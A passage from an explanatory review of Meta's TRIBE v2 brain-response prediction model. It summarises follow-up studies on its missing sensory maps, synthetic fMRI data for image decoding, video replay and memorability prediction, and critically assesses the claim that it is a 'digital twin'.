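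Strawa's test for left and right visual fields found no difference between the two sides of the brain. Strawa also looked for a map of pitch in v2's predictions, since different places in the human auditory cortex respond best to different frequencies. The test used tones from 175 hertz to 5.6 kilohertz, a range of five octaves. The preferred frequencies of the middle half of auditory points spanned only 0.14 octaves, with no gradient along the primary auditory cortex. Making the tones equally loud to a human listener didn't produce a map either.

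The visual map is probably missing because v2 averages its video features over the frame. The audio features aren't similarly averaged over frequency, so the missing pitch map has no equally obvious explanation. Strawa suggests that the cause may be training mostly on speech and film sound, the features of the audio model, or the way v2 combines them. The primary auditory cortex also contains only about 45 of the model's points, which limits how fine a map the test could detect.

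In a third visual test, Strawa used expanding rings to look for a map of distance from the centre of view, and the result depended on the rings' geometry. With the standard rings, v2 showed no such map, but with altered rings it showed an apparently correct one. Anyone who had tried only one of the altered versions would have concluded that v2 contains the map. Strawa advises against using v2 for experiments that depend on position or frequency, but considers it usable for those that depend on the kind of thing a person sees.

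In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) tested v2 on a less familiar experiment. An earlier team had scanned 20 people while they answered questions about data shown as either bubble charts or three-dimensional surfaces. Nasirzadeh Orang and While gave v2 the same charts as three-second still videos, 60 pairs in colour and 60 in grey. They then checked which type of chart produced more predicted activity in each brain area where the earlier team had found a difference.

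V2 got the direction right in 11 of 14 cases. If the cases were independent, guessing would do at least that well about 3 percent of the time. They aren't quite independent, because several involve the same areas and similar charts. V2 was right in seven of the eight cases in the occipital and fusiform cortex, which process what people see, and in four of the six elsewhere.

Outside the visual areas, most of the correct predictions involved tiny differences, of 0.011 to 0.021, compared with up to 0.142 in visual areas. One reason may be that the participants had to answer questions, while v2 received only the charts. Nasirzadeh Orang and While know of no straightforward way to give the model a task. But the missing task doesn't easily explain why v2 predicted the opposite of the human result in the left superior parietal lobule, an area involved in spatial processing.

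### Five components and a signal in the ventricles

D'Ascoli and colleagues also looked for familiar brain networks inside v2. They analysed the weights of the common output layer, which determine how each of the transformer's 1,152 outputs affects the predicted activity at each point on the cortex. They used independent component analysis to reduce these weights to five patterns that are as statistically independent as possible.

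The five patterns resemble the primary auditory cortex, the language network, the motion area, the default mode network and the visual system. To check this, d'Ascoli and colleagues correlated the patterns with five maps from NeuroSynth, a tool that combines published brain-imaging results by keyword. Each pattern closely matched one of the maps.

Researchers have long extracted similar networks from real fMRI recordings with the same kind of analysis. A model that accurately reproduces which parts of the cortex are active together would probably contain them too. The components are good evidence that v2 learned the main spatial patterns in its data, but they don't show how the brain produces those patterns. The analysis used a preset number of components, five, so it can't show how many distinct networks the model has learned.

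The team tested v2 with picture, sound and text, separately and together, as they had with the original TRIBE. Using all three improved predictions by up to 50 percent over the best single input, compared with up to 30 percent for the original. This doesn't necessarily mean that v2 combines the senses better. Removing slow drifts lowered v2's scores, and the same gain is a larger percentage of a lower score. For example, a gain of 0.03 is 30 percent of 0.10 but 50 percent of 0.06. As with the original, the gains could also arise without any neuron combining the senses.

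In one of v2's multimodal maps, both text and audio predict the signal in parts of the lateral ventricles, fluid-filled cavities included among v2's "subcortical" targets. That signal can't be local neural activity, so predicting a region's signal doesn't by itself show that v2 is predicting neural activity there. The ventricle signal might come from neighbouring tissue, pulsing blood and fluid, or small head movements that follow events in the film.

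The same influences could affect the real brain structures nearby. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that scores below the cortex were two to three times lower than in the cortex and fairly uniform across regions. A significant score in the thalamus or hippocampus therefore doesn't by itself show that v2 predicts neural activity there. A score clearly above that of the ventricles would be more convincing.

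### Synthetic recordings for decoding images

Models that decode images from brain activity usually need many hours of recordings from each person. In *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, a team at Meta tested whether v2 could supply some of this training data.

The team used recordings from eight people viewing photographs, four from the Natural Scenes Dataset and four from BOLD5000. They kept between 10 and 100 percent of each person's real training recordings. They then used v2 to predict responses to photographs the person had never seen, and added as many as 16 of these synthetic recordings for every real one.

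A separate decoder for each person learned to turn brain activity into an embedding of the photograph. The team tested the decoders only on real recordings, by checking whether the correct photograph was among the ten closest matches. Guessing would succeed 1 percent of the time for Natural Scenes, which had 1,000 test photographs, and about 9 percent of the time for BOLD5000, which had 112.

The synthetic data helped most when real data were scarce. They raised the accuracy of a ridge regression decoder on Natural Scenes by up to 53 percent when only 10 percent of the real data were used. The largest gain across the two datasets was 68 percent. These gains are relative, so a 68 percent gain would raise an accuracy of 10 percent to 16.8 percent.

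| Decoder and dataset | Real data in the full set | Real data needed to match it with synthetic data added |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, Natural Scenes | 10 hours | 7 hours |
| Ridge regression, BOLD5000 | 13.3 hours | 4 hours |
| Neural network, Natural Scenes | 10 hours | About 9 hours |
| Neural network, BOLD5000 | 13.3 hours | About 12 hours |

Synthetic data saved much less scanning time for the neural network decoder, which was stronger to begin with. Too much synthetic data could also make either decoder worse. The best proportion varied with the dataset and the decoder, and the team identified it after seeing the test results. A laboratory would have to choose it using separate validation data and might gain less.

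The savings on Natural Scenes were also measured using only one recording per photograph, although the participants saw each photograph three times. Averaging the three recordings would reduce the noise, so a decoder trained on all of them might benefit less from synthetic data.

Two controls show that v2's predictions carry information about the photographs. Replacing the predictions with random noise gave worse results, as did assigning them to the wrong photographs. But the team didn't try predictions from a simpler encoding model, so it is unclear how much the gains depend on v2 in particular.

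V2's synthetic recordings can't replace real recordings from the person being decoded. Trained only on synthetic recordings, the ridge decoder performed at chance on Natural Scenes and slightly above it on BOLD5000. The neural network decoder beat chance on both, but the best results still required real recordings. One would expect this because v2's predictions are for an average brain and don't capture the individual's anatomy or way of responding.

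The team also tested a model that reconstructs the photograph itself. Adding an equal amount of synthetic data to all the real data from Natural Scenes improved seven of eight measures of image quality for all four people. The correlation between the pixels of the real and reconstructed photographs rose from 0.055 to 0.145. Doubling the amount of synthetic data reduced the benefit.

### Predicting what people replay or remember

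Some earlier studies found that measured brain activity can help forecast what a wider public will like. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* describes a test of whether v2's predicted activity can do something similar. The researchers ran the released model on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos and calculated the overall strength of the predicted response each second:

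e(t) = √[(1/V) Σᵥ P(t, v)²]

Here P(t, v) is the predicted activity at point v and time t, and V is the number of points (20,484). They compared this curve with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows how often viewers return to each part of a video.

Both curves tend to change steadily over the first minute, which can produce a correlation unrelated to the content. The researchers therefore removed linear and quadratic trends from each. The remaining correlation averaged 0.058, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The loudness of the soundtrack gave a similar correlation, 0.040. Restricting the analysis to particular brain networks didn't change the result.

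A model trained on v2's full pattern of predicted activity reached a much higher correlation, 0.47 on videos it hadn't trained on, but predicting the average replay curve of the other videos did just as well. Once the researchers more thoroughly removed the shape the curves had in common, the model's output matched a video's own curve no better than it matched the curves of unrelated videos.

The study rules out a strong relationship for these videos, but a weak one remains possible. All 48 were popular, with at least 80,000 views, so the test can't show whether v2 could distinguish successes from failures. The released model also doesn't predict activity in the nucleus accumbens, a reward area below the cortex that featured in much of the earlier work. Nobody scanned people watching these videos, so the study can't show whether real brain activity would have done better than v2's predictions.

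Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, tried to predict how well people remember short videos. Rodrigues trained one regression on v2's predicted brain activity and another on features from V-JEPA 2, the video model that v2 builds on. The score was the rank correlation with how memorable each clip had proved:

| Dataset | Clips | Predicted brain activity | Video features |
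|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | 499 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem | 820 | 0.415 | 0.368 |

Rodrigues expected the predicted brain activity to win on Memento10k, but reports that it lost. V2 calculates its response from the features it receives, so it can't add information about the clip. It can only make some of the information already in those features easier for a regression to use, which apparently helped on VideoMem.

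Even that advantage may partly reflect the choice of video features. Rodrigues's video features have 1,024 numbers, while the version of V-JEPA 2 inside TRIBE v2 produces 1,408 per layer. If the comparison used a smaller video model, the predicted brain activity was based on better video features than the ones it was compared with.

### Is TRIBE v2 a digital twin?

In its announcement, Meta describes v2 as "a digital twin of human neural activity" that lets researchers test theories "without requiring human subjects". Later in the announcement, it claims only that researchers won't need human subjects "in every experiment".

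In engineering, a digital twin is usually a model of one particular object, such as a jet engine, that engineers keep updating with measurements from that object. The released v2 predicts the response of an average person and contains no weights for any individual, so it isn't a digital twin in this sense. A version fine-tuned on one person's brain recordings would be closer to one.

Neuroscientists also use the term more loosely, for models that learn from recordings to predict responses to new stimuli. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which examines such models of the mouse visual cortex, reports that predictive accuracy doesn't fully characterise what a model represents internally. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that models like v2 don't directly explain how receptors, the balance of excitation and inhibition, or anatomical connections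 generate the activity the models predict.

D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI is too slow to capture the millisecond dynamics of neurons, and that v2 has no inputs for smell, touch or balance. They also note that v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and represents a fixed, healthy adult brain, leaving out development and disease. Meta nevertheless mentions speeding up breakthroughs in treating neurological disorders in its announcement, though none of the tests in the v2 paper address this.

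Outside researchers disagree about how much such a model can contribute. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, said in IBM Think's *The brain in the machine* that large generative models "cannot advance our understanding of the brain", because understanding requires explanation. Stanislaw Wozniak of IBM Research considers them useful for finding patterns in large datasets, though less robust than brains in unfamiliar conditions. His colleague Takuya Ito compares them to a new imaging technology that can speed up the search for hypotheses, but researchers must then verify those hypotheses. Jean-Rémi King, one of v2's developers, cautioned that its predictions for new stimuli and people still need experimental testing.
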